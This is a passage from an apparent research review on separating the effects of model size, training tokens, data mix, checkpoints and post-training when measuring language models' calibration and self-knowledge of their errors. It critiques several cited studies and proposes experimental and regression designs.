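Ai2 also publishes the training text, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. Researchers can therefore check whether a particular fact was in a model's training text, which is impossible for most model families. But parameter count and training tokens rise together in this family too. The OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters were trained on about 4, 5 and 6 trillion tokens, respectively.

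Delphi is a set of models from the open research project Marin, whose *About Delphi* describes it as inspired by Pythia. It includes groups of models trained with the same amount of computation. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so within a group, twice the parameters means half the tokens, and the slope of AUROC against log N is b₁ − b₂. Across groups, if tokens rise in proportion to size, the slope is b₁ + b₂. With the invented numbers above, these slopes would be −0.010 and 0.038 per doubling. Half their sum is the effect of doubling the parameters, 0.014, and half their difference is the effect of doubling the tokens, 0.024.

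Such grids include models like Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which has about one training token per parameter and may answer too few factual questions correctly to be useful for studying how models judge factual answers. Pythia has a similar weakness, since even its largest model scores close to chance on MMLU. When models score near chance, AUROC rises merely because a better model guesses less, as shown earlier, so studies using these suites need easier questions.

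### Why an early checkpoint isn't a shorter run

Filling in the two-by-two table with checkpoints introduces a difference in learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. A model saved 100 billion tokens into a longer run has been trained at different learning rates from one whose full run was 100 billion tokens.

Developers usually raise the learning rate at the start of training and then lower it gradually, which makes the updates smaller. Under one common schedule, the rate follows a cosine curve down to 5% of its peak. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, the rate is still about 98% of its peak after 100 billion, whereas a run planned for 100 billion tokens would end at 5%. A checkpoint saved at 100 billion tokens in the longer run has seen the same text as the shorter run's final model, but it hasn't had the final small updates, which usually improve predictions noticeably.

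If finishing the schedule raises AUROC by 0.03, a true gain of 0.05 from the extra text will look like 0.08. The same error can affect a comparison of model sizes if only one model has finished training, as in the checkpoint matching for accuracy described earlier. Developers often also change the data mix near the end of training. An early checkpoint then differs from the finished model in amount of text, learning rate and data mix.

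Researchers can use less compute than separate runs require by keeping the learning rate constant for most of the long run and branching short runs from it. To get a finished model at 100 billion tokens, they copy the checkpoint at 80 billion and lower the learning rate over the next 20 billion. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues released more than 4,000 checkpoints of models with up to 2 billion parameters, including some from runs that tested different learning rates and this final decrease.

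### More facts or more repetitions

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, avoided the checkpoint problem by training a separate model for each training length, with its own complete learning-rate schedule. They also varied the amount of data and the model size, which ranged from 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, not counting token embeddings. Their training text came from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object.

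The researchers tested a model by giving it a subject and a relation and letting it supply the object. They counted the answer as a hallucination if that object never appeared with that subject and relation in the training text, so they could grade every answer without a human or a second model.

Each fact appeared once per pass through the data, so the number of training tokens could grow through more passes or more facts. Making more passes over the same facts generally reduced hallucinations about them. Adding new facts, with the same model size and number of passes, increased hallucinations because the model had more to memorise.

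Total tokens alone can therefore be misleading. A hundred passes over 1% of the facts took as many training steps as ten passes over 10% of them, so the two runs would be identical in a regression on log D. But at a given size, the first model should hallucinate less on facts in its training data, since it has a tenth as many to learn and trains on each one ten times as often.

Training for twenty or more passes over the data brought hallucinations about the training facts close to their minimum for a given model size, but could make answers about other facts worse. The largest model, trained longest on the smallest dataset, still hallucinated on about 5% of the facts it had seen, and every model hallucinated on at least 50% of unseen facts. Hron and colleagues expect that enlarging a dataset of ordinary text would have a different effect, because ordinary text repeats many facts in different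 words.

They then trained detectors to find each model's hallucinations. The strongest detectors were copies of the model with all their weights retrained for the task. The area under the precision-recall curve was lowest for the largest, longest-trained models, and the researchers concluded that the hallucinations of larger models are harder to detect.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the area alone. They state that the area doesn't depend on the hallucination rate, but its chance value equals that rate, as shown earlier. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of right answers. If half of a model's answers are hallucinations, 94% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 5% are hallucinations, that share falls to 46%, even though the detector is just as good at telling hallucinations from right answers.

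The larger models' detectors also had fewer hallucinations to learn from, which may have affected Hager and colleagues' probes too. Hron and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance strongly affected their detectors and that they tried no other correction. Their results therefore leave open whether larger models' remaining hallucinations are harder to recognise, although they are good evidence that larger models hallucinate less on a fixed set of facts. AUROC, or a precision-recall area reweighted to a common hallucination rate, would be a better test of detection.

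### Studies of next-token distributions

Two later studies measured how next-token distributions (the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word piece) change with model size. Neither tests whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but both show how training data can complicate a size trend.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's uncertainty about the text it writes with its average error in predicting human text. The two are equal in a calibrated model. In practice, uncertainty grows as the model writes, because each small mistake becomes part of the input for the next step.

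They tested four model families, from 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopaedia articles, stories and programming solutions. For each family, they fitted calibration error as a power of parameter count. The table gives the approximate exponents and what they imply for the calibration error of a model ten times as large.

| Families | Exponent, articles and stories | Error removed | Exponent, programming | Error removed |
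|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and Llama 2 | 0 | 0% | −0.2 | 37% |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | −0.13 | 26% | −0.35 | 55% |

On ordinary prose, calibration improves slowly with size or not at all. The difference between older and newer model families matters as much as this trend. Cao and colleagues suspect that newer data mixes cause the difference, especially a late stage of training on better and less varied text. But they note that only Pythia's training details are public, so they can't separate the effects of model size, dataset size and dataset composition.

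They explain the slow improvement with a simple model of rare words, in which a text generator goes off course when it produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of this happening shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more text barely helps. For code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of about −0.33.

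This theory concerns the amount of training text, and the researchers apply it to parameter count by assuming that developers increase both in proportion. That assumption fails for Pythia, whose models were all trained on the same text. The theory therefore predicts no improvement with size, but Pythia's error on programming fell as size increased, so parameter count must have some effect that the theory leaves out.

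In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) come closer to separating size from data. They measured how much models with the same design but different seeds disagree. The models disagree a lot if their average prediction is much better than a typical single prediction.

Disagreement fell slowly with parameter count N, in proportion to N^(−γ), with γ between 0.12 and 0.20 in the public families. For Pythia, whose models all train on the same amount of text, γ was 0.14, so a model ten times as large has about 27% less disagreement.

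Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had to train their own small models, which predict single bytes, to study how the amount of training text affects disagreement. They explain that the public model families lack finished runs at different training lengths. In their models, disagreement changed little once the training text exceeded about 25 bytes per parameter.

Delphi had the steepest decline, with γ at 0.20, but from the smallest to the largest of the eleven sizes in the study, parameters rose 22-fold and tokens 131-fold. The smallest model had fewer than three tokens, or roughly 13 bytes, per parameter. In the character models, extra text still reduced disagreement at that ratio. Some of Delphi's apparent size effect may therefore come from the larger models' extra text per parameter, and the researchers note that the trend combines size and data.

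DataDecide lets us compare two data mixes, C4 (filtered web text) and Dolma (web text, books, code and other sources). At each of four model sizes, disagreement was 2% to 6% lower with Dolma. Disagreement fell by about a quarter with both mixes from the smallest of these sizes (191 million parameters) to the largest (1.28 billion). The size trend therefore depends little on which of the two mixes was used, but it still includes the effect of training the larger models on more text.

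The estimate of γ also depended on which runs were included. The researchers excluded Pythia runs with unusually poor predictions. In a sensitivity check on recent web text, γ was 0.169 with all available runs and 0.138 without the outliers. A study with one run per size couldn't have identified an outlier or measured its effect.

Next-token calibration is a poor guide to the calibration of confidence in whole answers. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured the ECE of each model's most likely next token, which was at most 1.3 percentage points for the Qwen2.5 base models, even at the smallest size. By contrast, when a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters stated its confidence in its answers to science questions, the ECE was about 50 points, as reported earlier.

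### Post-training

Two models with the same parameter count, training tokens and data mix can still differ in post-training. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested the effect of post-training with SALT, a benchmark of tasks with long answers whose parts a program can check individually, such as the numbers in the product of two matrices. They compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models of the same architecture and size, so parameter count can't explain the differences between them.

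Reasoning raised accuracy, measured as the share of generated pieces that were correct, by 78% relative to the ordinary models. It also lowered ECE but worsened AUROC. The size of the fall in AUROC is uncertain, because the main text gives 23%, while an appendix gives a median of about 5% for reasoning models alone and 12% when the prompt also asked them to reason step by step. Starting from an AUROC of 0.70, a 5% fall would leave 0.67 and a 23% fall would leave 0.54, which is close to chance.

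The improvement in ECE seems to come from accuracy, because reasoning had no significant effect on ECE once Amit and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. Even after controlling for size, they found that higher accuracy went with lower ECE among less accurate models and with higher ECE among more accurate ones. The constant confidence described earlier produces the same pattern.

They describe the worse ranking as a separate side effect of reasoning, but they made no such adjustment for AUROC. They report no correlation between accuracy and AUROC across their finished models, but as with the image classifiers discussed earlier, this doesn't rule out an effect of accuracy on AUROC.

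The way they measured confidence may also contribute, because they scored only the final answer and ignored the reasoning before it. A model that has worked out a number and then copies it into its answer may give that number a probability near 1, whether it is right or wrong. Any doubt would have appeared earlier, in the reasoning. The result still matters to an operator who uses the probabilities of the final answer, but it doesn't show that the model has lost information about its mistakes.

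Post-training may also affect large and small models differently, even when all sizes get the same recipe. In Cao and colleagues' study, instruction tuning reduced uncertainty more in larger Qwen2.5 models than in smaller ones, but this pattern didn't hold in every model family.

### The smallest design that separates them

If size, tokens and data mix simply add up, four combinations are enough:

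| Size | Tokens | Data mix |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Few | A |
| Small | Many | B |
| Large | Few | B |
| Large | Many | A |

Each model size appears once with each amount of training text and once with each data mix, so the effects of text amount and mix cancel when the researcher compares the average of the large models with the average of the small ones.

The effects of training tokens and data mix no longer cancel if one factor changes the effect of another. Suppose that size has no effect, and that mix B raises AUROC from 0.62 to 0.68, but only in long training runs. The small models then average 0.65 and the large ones 0.62, so increasing size seems to lower AUROC. Testing all eight combinations of two sizes, two amounts of text and two mixes avoids this error and shows which factors interact.

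Each combination also needs several seeds. Suppose AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds. The difference between one small and one large run then has a 95% interval of about ±0.055, too wide to detect a 0.04 effect of model size. With three seeds for each of the eight combinations, the researcher compares twelve large runs with twelve small ones, and the interval shrinks to about ±0.017. More seeds don't reduce the error from having few questions, so the interval should also account for the choice of questions, for example by bootstrapping them.

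Each run needs its own seed from the start of training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models which shared the first half of their training disagreed about 63% less than independent runs did. By their formula, sharing only the first tenth would reduce disagreement by 31%. Runs branched from one checkpoint would therefore make the results look more reliable than they are.

A few other conditions keep the comparison clean:

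- Every run finishes its own learning-rate schedule, with a peak rate suited to its size.
- Both mixes have the same number of tokens and repeat their text equally often. If one contains more of the facts in the test, the researcher should also compare the models at equal accuracy.
- All models use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into word pieces.
- The researcher tests the models before any post-training, then gives all of them the same post-training and tests them again.

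With the sizes and token counts of the invented example, 24 runs would take about 3 × 10²³ operations, three times as many as Delphi's largest run. Most of these would go to the six runs with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Training models of 1 and 4 billion parameters on either 25 or 100 billion tokens would cut the total to about 2 × 10²². If size still added 0.014 per doubling, the two doublings from 1 to 4 billion parameters would add 0.028, which is larger than the ±0.017 interval. The weakest models would be trained on only 25 billion tokens, so the researcher should first check that they can answer at least a hundred of the test questions correctly.

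## Comparing models from different families

Few researchers can afford to train 24 models, so most studies of size use existing models from several developers. Such a study can find that self-knowledge rises with size across all its models even when it falls with size within every family.

### How pooling can reverse a trend

Suppose that researchers measure AUROC at equal accuracy for six models from two families.

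| Family A | AUROC | Family B | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.70 | 14 billion parameters | 0.80 |
| 3 billion | 0.68 | 32 billion | 0.78 |
| 8 billion | 0.66 | 70 billion | 0.76 |

AUROC falls by 0.013 with each doubling of size in family A and by 0.017 in family B. But a straight line fitted to all six models rises by 0.016 per doubling, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The line rises because family B's models are all larger than family A's and have AUROCs 0.10 higher on average. The higher AUROCs may be due to better training data.

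Someone who relied on the line fitted to both families together would pick the 70-billion-parameter model for its self-knowledge, although the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family has better self-knowledge. Adding more model sizes from these two families would make the estimate of the slope more precise, but it would still be misleading.

### What differs between families

Families differ in many ways that can affect a confidence score or a model's place on the size axis.

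- Training text differs in amount and content. If one family's text happens to include the test questions, both its accuracy and its confidence on them will be higher.
- Each family has its own tokenizer, which affects the average probability per token. An answer with a probability of 0.25 scores 0.25 if it is one token, but 0.5 if it is two equally likely ones, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Tokenizers tend to split rare names into more pieces than common words, so the order of the answers can change as well as the level of confidence.
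- Post-training affects how a model states its confidence and whether it reasons before answering. In the benchmark by Tao and colleagues, switching on reasoning raised the AUROC of Qwen3 4B's stated confidence from 0.691 to 0.783. Its accuracy also rose, from 52.9% to 76.6%.
- Newer small models can beat older large ones. In the same benchmark, the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, had an AUROC of only 0.638, which is lower than that of Qwen3 4B, from 2025, even without reasoning.
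- A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but activates only 3 billion at a time, so a researcher could plot it at either size.
- Many developers don't disclose the sizes of their commercial models. A study of size has to leave these models out or guess.

### Size trends among 523 image classifiers

Galil and colleagues' study of 523 image classifiers is the clearest real example of trends that depend on family. Each classifier's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen category. Size and ECE had almost no correlation across all the classifiers, but a strong one within many families.

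The table gives rank correlations between parameter count and each metric. A positive correlation means that larger models did better, which in the last column means a lower ECE.

| Architecture | Models | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 10 | 0.77 | −0.90 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.79 | 0.94 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.63 | −0.47 |
| ResNet | 33 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

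Larger DLA networks ranked their answers better, as measured by AUROC, but were worse calibrated, and larger XCiT networks did the reverse. Size helped both metrics in NFNet and hurt both in EfficientNetV2. AUROC rose with size in 25 of the 43 families in the full results, and calibration improved in 26. A study of only one family could therefore have found that size helps or hurts either metric.

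Galil and colleagues overstate the pattern for AUROC when they write that each family tends to have a strong correlation. Only six of the 15 families with at least ten models had a correlation of 0.5 or more in either direction. Many of the smaller families have so few models that a strong correlation means little. With four models, chance alone would produce a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, one time in 12.

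These correlations also don't control for accuracy. Among the XCiT networks, AUROC fell as size and accuracy rose, so larger networks may have lower AUROCs merely because they make fewer easily detected mistakes. The study shows that trends in the raw scores depend on the family, but not whether trends in self-knowledge do. The trends may also be more or less consistent in language models.

### Distillation and other differences in training

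Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of classifiers with the same architecture that differed in only one training technique. Distillation almost always improved AUROC, and it improved both AUROC and ECE more than adversarial training, pretraining on a larger dataset or learning from partly labelled data did. It helped even when the teacher was much worse than the student on both metrics.

Pruned networks tended to improve on both metrics when distilled from a different model, but on only one when distilled from their own unpruned original. Pruning without distillation improved neither metric.

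If distillation has the same effect on language models, it could hide an advantage of larger models, because developers often distil only their smaller ones. But the result may not apply to language models, since the distilled DeepSeek model mentioned at the start was unreliable for its size.

Distillation may also change the size trend. The correlation between size and AUROC was −0.79 for undistilled XCiT networks and 0.35 for distilled ones. The correlation between size and calibration was 0.94 without distillation and 0.02 with it. Both correlations changed in the same directions for the three other architectures that appear with and without distillation, but each of those had only four distilled models. The distilled XCiT networks also varied in image resolution, so distillation may not be the only cause.

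Even a full description of the training may not explain why two groups of models differ. Several teams had trained vision transformers (ViTs), and some of their recipes produced the best classifiers in the study while others produced mediocre ones. Galil and colleagues ruled out the obvious explanations. In eight matched pairs, for example, pretraining raised AUROC by only 0.16 percentage points. Only the batch size, the number of images processed before each update, separated the successful recipes from the others. It was 4,096 in the successful recipes and at most 2,048 in the rest, but the researchers doubted that this could account for such a large gap.

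### The benchmark of 80 language models

Tao and colleagues claim that, across all 80 of their models, larger ones tend to have lower ECE and higher AUROC, whether confidence is measured from token probabilities, a stated number or hedging words. Their evidence is a set of scatter plots in which bigger markers stand for bigger models, from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. They make a separate claim about size from the Qwen3 series.

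The plots contain fewer than 80 independent comparisons. In the results table, 29 entries are versions of eight Qwen3 models, such as compressed copies or the same model with reasoning switched on. Another 19 are commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, most of undisclosed size.

The team also compared the three scores on the pooled results and found that hedging words did best, by roughly 10% on both metrics. Differences between families matter less in this comparison, because nearly every model contributes to all three averages. But as described earlier, badly formatted answers inflate the AUROC of hedging words for small models.

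The team also concludes that reliable uncertainty is a separate ability from accuracy. Its main example is Qwen3-235B-A22B with reasoning, which had some of the best uncertainty scores despite an accuracy of 67%, about 15 points below models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1. However, the paper's results table gives this model an accuracy of 88.0%, higher than DeepSeek-R1 (84.6%) and GPT-4.1 (79.1%). The lower figure may count unusable responses as wrong. If the table is right, the example doesn't support the conclusion.

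For the second claim, the team compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters "to isolate the effect of model size". The table shows the results for stated confidence and token probability.

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, token probability before post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 24.8% | 0.663 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.575 |
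| 1.7 billion | 39.9% | 0.499 | 0.584 | 0.616 | 0.560 |
| 4 billion | 52.9% | 0.370 | 0.691 | 0.654 | 0.573 |
| 8 billion | 58.7% | 0.320 | 0.712 | 0.572 | 0.565 |
| 14 billion | 63.2% | 0.266 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.595 |
| 32 billion | 69.7% | 0.228 | 0.689 | 0.688 | not tested |

The fall in ECE comes almost entirely from rising accuracy. At every size, accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.90 and 0.93, as they would if the model's average confidence were always about 0.9.

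The team says the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters consistently outperform the smaller ones on both metrics. But the AUROC of stated confidence was highest at 8 billion parameters and was 0.023 lower at 32 billion. With thousands of questions per model, that drop is too large to be sampling noise.

Comparing models within Qwen3 removes differences in developer, generation and tokenizer. These six models also use all their parameters for every token, so each has only one parameter count to compare. But the comparison doesn't control for accuracy, which nearly triples, or for the number of unusable responses. The 32-billion-parameter model also had different post-training from the others, as described earlier.

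The last column, which covers models before post-training, shows almost no size trend. From 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC of token probability stayed between 0.56 and 0.60, even though accuracy rose from 27.5% to 59.3%. In the post-trained versions, this AUROC rose with size from 0.570 to 0.700. For stated confidence, post-training raised AUROC by 0.025 in the smallest model and 0.080 in the 14-billion-parameter model. Two families with different post-training could therefore have different size trends even if their original models were equally good at judging their answers.

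The paper reports that post-training consistently improved both AUROC and ECE for all three scores. In its table, AUROC improved in 16 of 18 comparisons, but the ECE of token probability got worse in all six models tested.

Qwen3-30B-A3B illustrates the difficulty of placing a mixture-of-experts model on a size axis. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.733, higher than that of any of the six models in the table. At 30 billion parameters, it supports the idea that larger models do better, but at 3 billion it is a counterexample. (The team says it is also better calibrated than the 32-billion-parameter model when confidence comes from hedging words. That is true with reasoning, but without it the ECE was 0.243, against 0.218.)

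### A trend across two developers

*SELFDOUBT* introduces an uncertainty score for models that write out their reasoning. It divides the number of expressions of doubt, such as "maybe", by one plus the number of expressions that signal a check, such as "verify". It then combines this ratio with the model's stated confidence after putting both on a common scale. Across seven models and three sets of questions, the score's average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.741 for semantic entropy, which needs ten samples per question.

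An appendix reports, based on four models, that AUROC generally improves with model size. The table adds the total and active parameter counts that OpenAI has published for its two models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 0.7745 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14 billion | 14 billion | 0.7876 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 0.7908 |
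| GPT OSS 120B | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 0.8406 |

Most of the rise in AUROC happens within families, although the smallest and largest models come from different developers. AUROC rises by 0.013 within Qwen3 and 0.050 within GPT OSS, but by only 0.003 from the larger Qwen3 model to the smaller GPT OSS model.

The bigger problem is that the correlation between size and AUROC depends on how size is measured. Ranking the models by total parameters gives the same order as ranking them by AUROC, a rank correlation of 1. With active parameters, the rank correlation is 0, because Qwen3 14B becomes the largest model.

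AUROC also fell with size on some individual tests, which the averages don't show. It rose in four of the six within-family comparisons. On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it fell from 0.808 to 0.736 in Qwen3 but rose from 0.736 to 0.844 in GPT OSS. With so few questions, a difference between two AUROCs has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.09 if about 60% of the answers are right. The fall in Qwen3 could therefore be chance, and the rise in GPT OSS is only just outside that range.

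Part of the trend may come from how the score was built. The researchers made a separate list of expressions for each model and chose the cut-offs by inspection, so the lists may fit some models better than others. The size of the trend also depends on which score is used. From the smallest model to the largest, the average AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.65 to 0.84, while that of semantic entropy rose only from 0.73 to 0.77.

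### Separating trends within and between families

A regression can estimate both kinds of trend at once. Let x be the base-2 logarithm of a model's size, so that adding 1 to x means doubling the size, and let m be the average of x in the model's family. For model i in family j,

AUROC_ij = b₀ + b_W (x_ij − m_j) + b_B m_j + u_j + v_j (x_ij − m_j) + e_ij

- b₀ is the intercept, which sets the overall level.
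- b_W is the average change in AUROC when size doubles within a family.
- b_B is the difference in AUROC between families when one family's models are on average twice as large as the other's. It includes the effects of everything else that differs between such families.
- u_j is how far family j lies above or below the level that its average size predicts.
- v_j is how far family j's own slope differs from b_W. Without this term, the regression would assume that size has the same effect in every family.
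- e_ij is whatever remains for the individual model, including the error from having a limited number of questions.

In the invented example, b_W is −0.015 and b_B is 0.029. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the two. Differences between the families account for 71% of the variation in x, so the pooled slope is 0.71 × 0.029 − 0.29 × 0.015, or 0.016.

The number of families limits the precision of both estimates. Each family contributes only one average to b_B. With two families, the line passes exactly through both averages, so its uncertainty can't be estimated. For b_W, each family contributes one slope. If the true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.02, five families give a 95% interval of about ±0.025 at best, and twenty give ±0.009. Testing more sizes within each family can't make the intervals narrower than this. A regression that ignores families and treats every model as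 independent usually gives intervals that are too narrow.

Tao and colleagues' results include six families with at least two suitable sizes each. All the models in the table had post-training, use all their parameters for every token, and answered without reasoning mode. Llama 3.2 is missing because Meta derived both Llama 3.2 models from Llama 3.1. Each slope is the change in AUROC per doubling of model size.

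| Family | Sizes, in billions | Stated confidence, smallest → largest | Slope | Hedging words, smallest → largest | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 9, 27 | 0.546 → 0.611 | 0.041 | 0.671 → 0.737 | 0.042 |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 0.513 → 0.718 | 0.043 | 0.754 → 0.747 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70, 405 | 0.599 → 0.712 | 0.020 | 0.755 → 0.729 | −0.005 |
| Phi-3 | 3.8, 14 | 0.575 → 0.611 | 0.019 | 0.748 → 0.742 | −0.003 |
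| Qwen2.5 | 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.596 → 0.709 | 0.034 | 0.767 → 0.737 | −0.007 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 0.526 → 0.689 | 0.032 | 0.763 → 0.705 | −0.012 |

A simple version of the regression averages the six slopes to estimate b_W, then fits a line to the six family averages to estimate b_B. For stated confidence, b_W is 0.031, with a 95% interval of ±0.011, so the rise in the pooled data is not caused by mixing families. But the rise may not reflect better self-knowledge, because accuracy also rose with size in all six families and the smallest models were close to guessing.

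The between-family slope for stated confidence is 0.002, with an interval of ±0.035. Six families are too few to tell whether families with larger models do better or worse.

### Leaving out one family at a time

A researcher can check whether a result depends on one family by repeating the analysis, leaving out one family at a time. For stated confidence, the average within-family slope then stays between 0.029 and 0.034. For hedging words, it is 0.002 with all six families but −0.005 without Gemma 2, which has only two models. Because the sign of the hedging average depends on those two models, it doesn't support a general claim in either direction.

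The between-family slope for stated confidence depends even more on which families are included. Excluding Llama 3.1, whose models are on average much larger than those of the other families, changes the slope from 0.002 to −0.030.

Families from the same developer may also share data and methods. The six families come from only four developers, because Google and Alibaba each made two. Leaving out one developer at a time gives within-family slopes for stated confidence between 0.026 and 0.034, so that result doesn't depend on any one developer.

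### How researchers have modelled accuracy across families

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) studied how much the differences between families matter for accuracy in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*. They collected 92 open models without post-training, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They first predicted each model's benchmark scores from its size and number of training tokens, then added details of its architecture and training data as predictors.

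The added details reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. On MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, the average error was 12.3 percentage points when every model got the same predicted score. It fell to 4.0 points when the predictions used model size and training tokens, and to 3.5 when they used all the details. Accuracy is therefore closely tied to size and training tokens even across families, so a pooled trend in AUROC will nearly always include an effect of accuracy.

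Because many developers don't publish their data mix, Liu and colleagues also estimated it from what the models write. They generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model without a prompt and classified them as web text, code, books and so on. Where the true mix was known, the estimated share of web text correlated with the true share at 0.92. A study of self-knowledge could use such estimates to adjust for differences in data between families.

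The researchers repeated the analysis with 50 random seeds and tested whether the added details helped consistently. Some p-values were below 10⁻¹⁸, but all the repetitions used the same 92 models, so these values are little evidence of how well the predictions would work for a new family. The researchers trained the predictor on two thirds of the models and tested it on the rest. Unless such a split keeps each family together, the predictor can learn from models in the same families as those it is tested on. Holding out whole families would be a harder test.

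Liu and colleagues warn that their data are observational and include few models above 50 billion parameters. To check two of their findings, they trained 460-million-parameter models on different data mixes, and the results largely agreed. They contrast their approach with *Observational Scaling Laws* by Ruan and colleagues (2024), which predicts a model's performance on one task from its performance on others. Researchers could study self-knowledge in a similar way by predicting AUROC from accuracy on several tests, then testing whether adding model size improves the prediction.

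### What a comparison across families can support

A trend found in a controlled experiment within one family may be peculiar to that family, and data from many families show how general it is. If Galil and colleagues had tested only XCiT networks, they would have concluded that larger classifiers rank their answers worse.

Comparisons across families also cover a wider range of sizes. The Qwen3 models in the table above stop at 32 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1 runs from 8 to 405 billion. Because the two ranges overlap, a researcher can compare the families at similar sizes before relying on Llama alone for the largest sizes. The sizes of the invented families A and B don't overlap, so nobody could tell from those six models how a large family A model would do.

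Adding more model families to a study can't remove a confound that they all share. If nearly every developer trains its larger models on more text or distils its smaller ones, the same misleading trend can appear across families.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| Larger released models tend to have higher AUROCs | A pooled trend, with one version of each model and a stated definition of size |
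| AUROC tends to rise with size within a family | Slopes in the same direction in many families from different developers |
| Self-knowledge tends to rise with size within a family | The same, with models compared at equal accuracy |
| More parameters improve self-knowledge | The same, with equal training text and post-training at every size |
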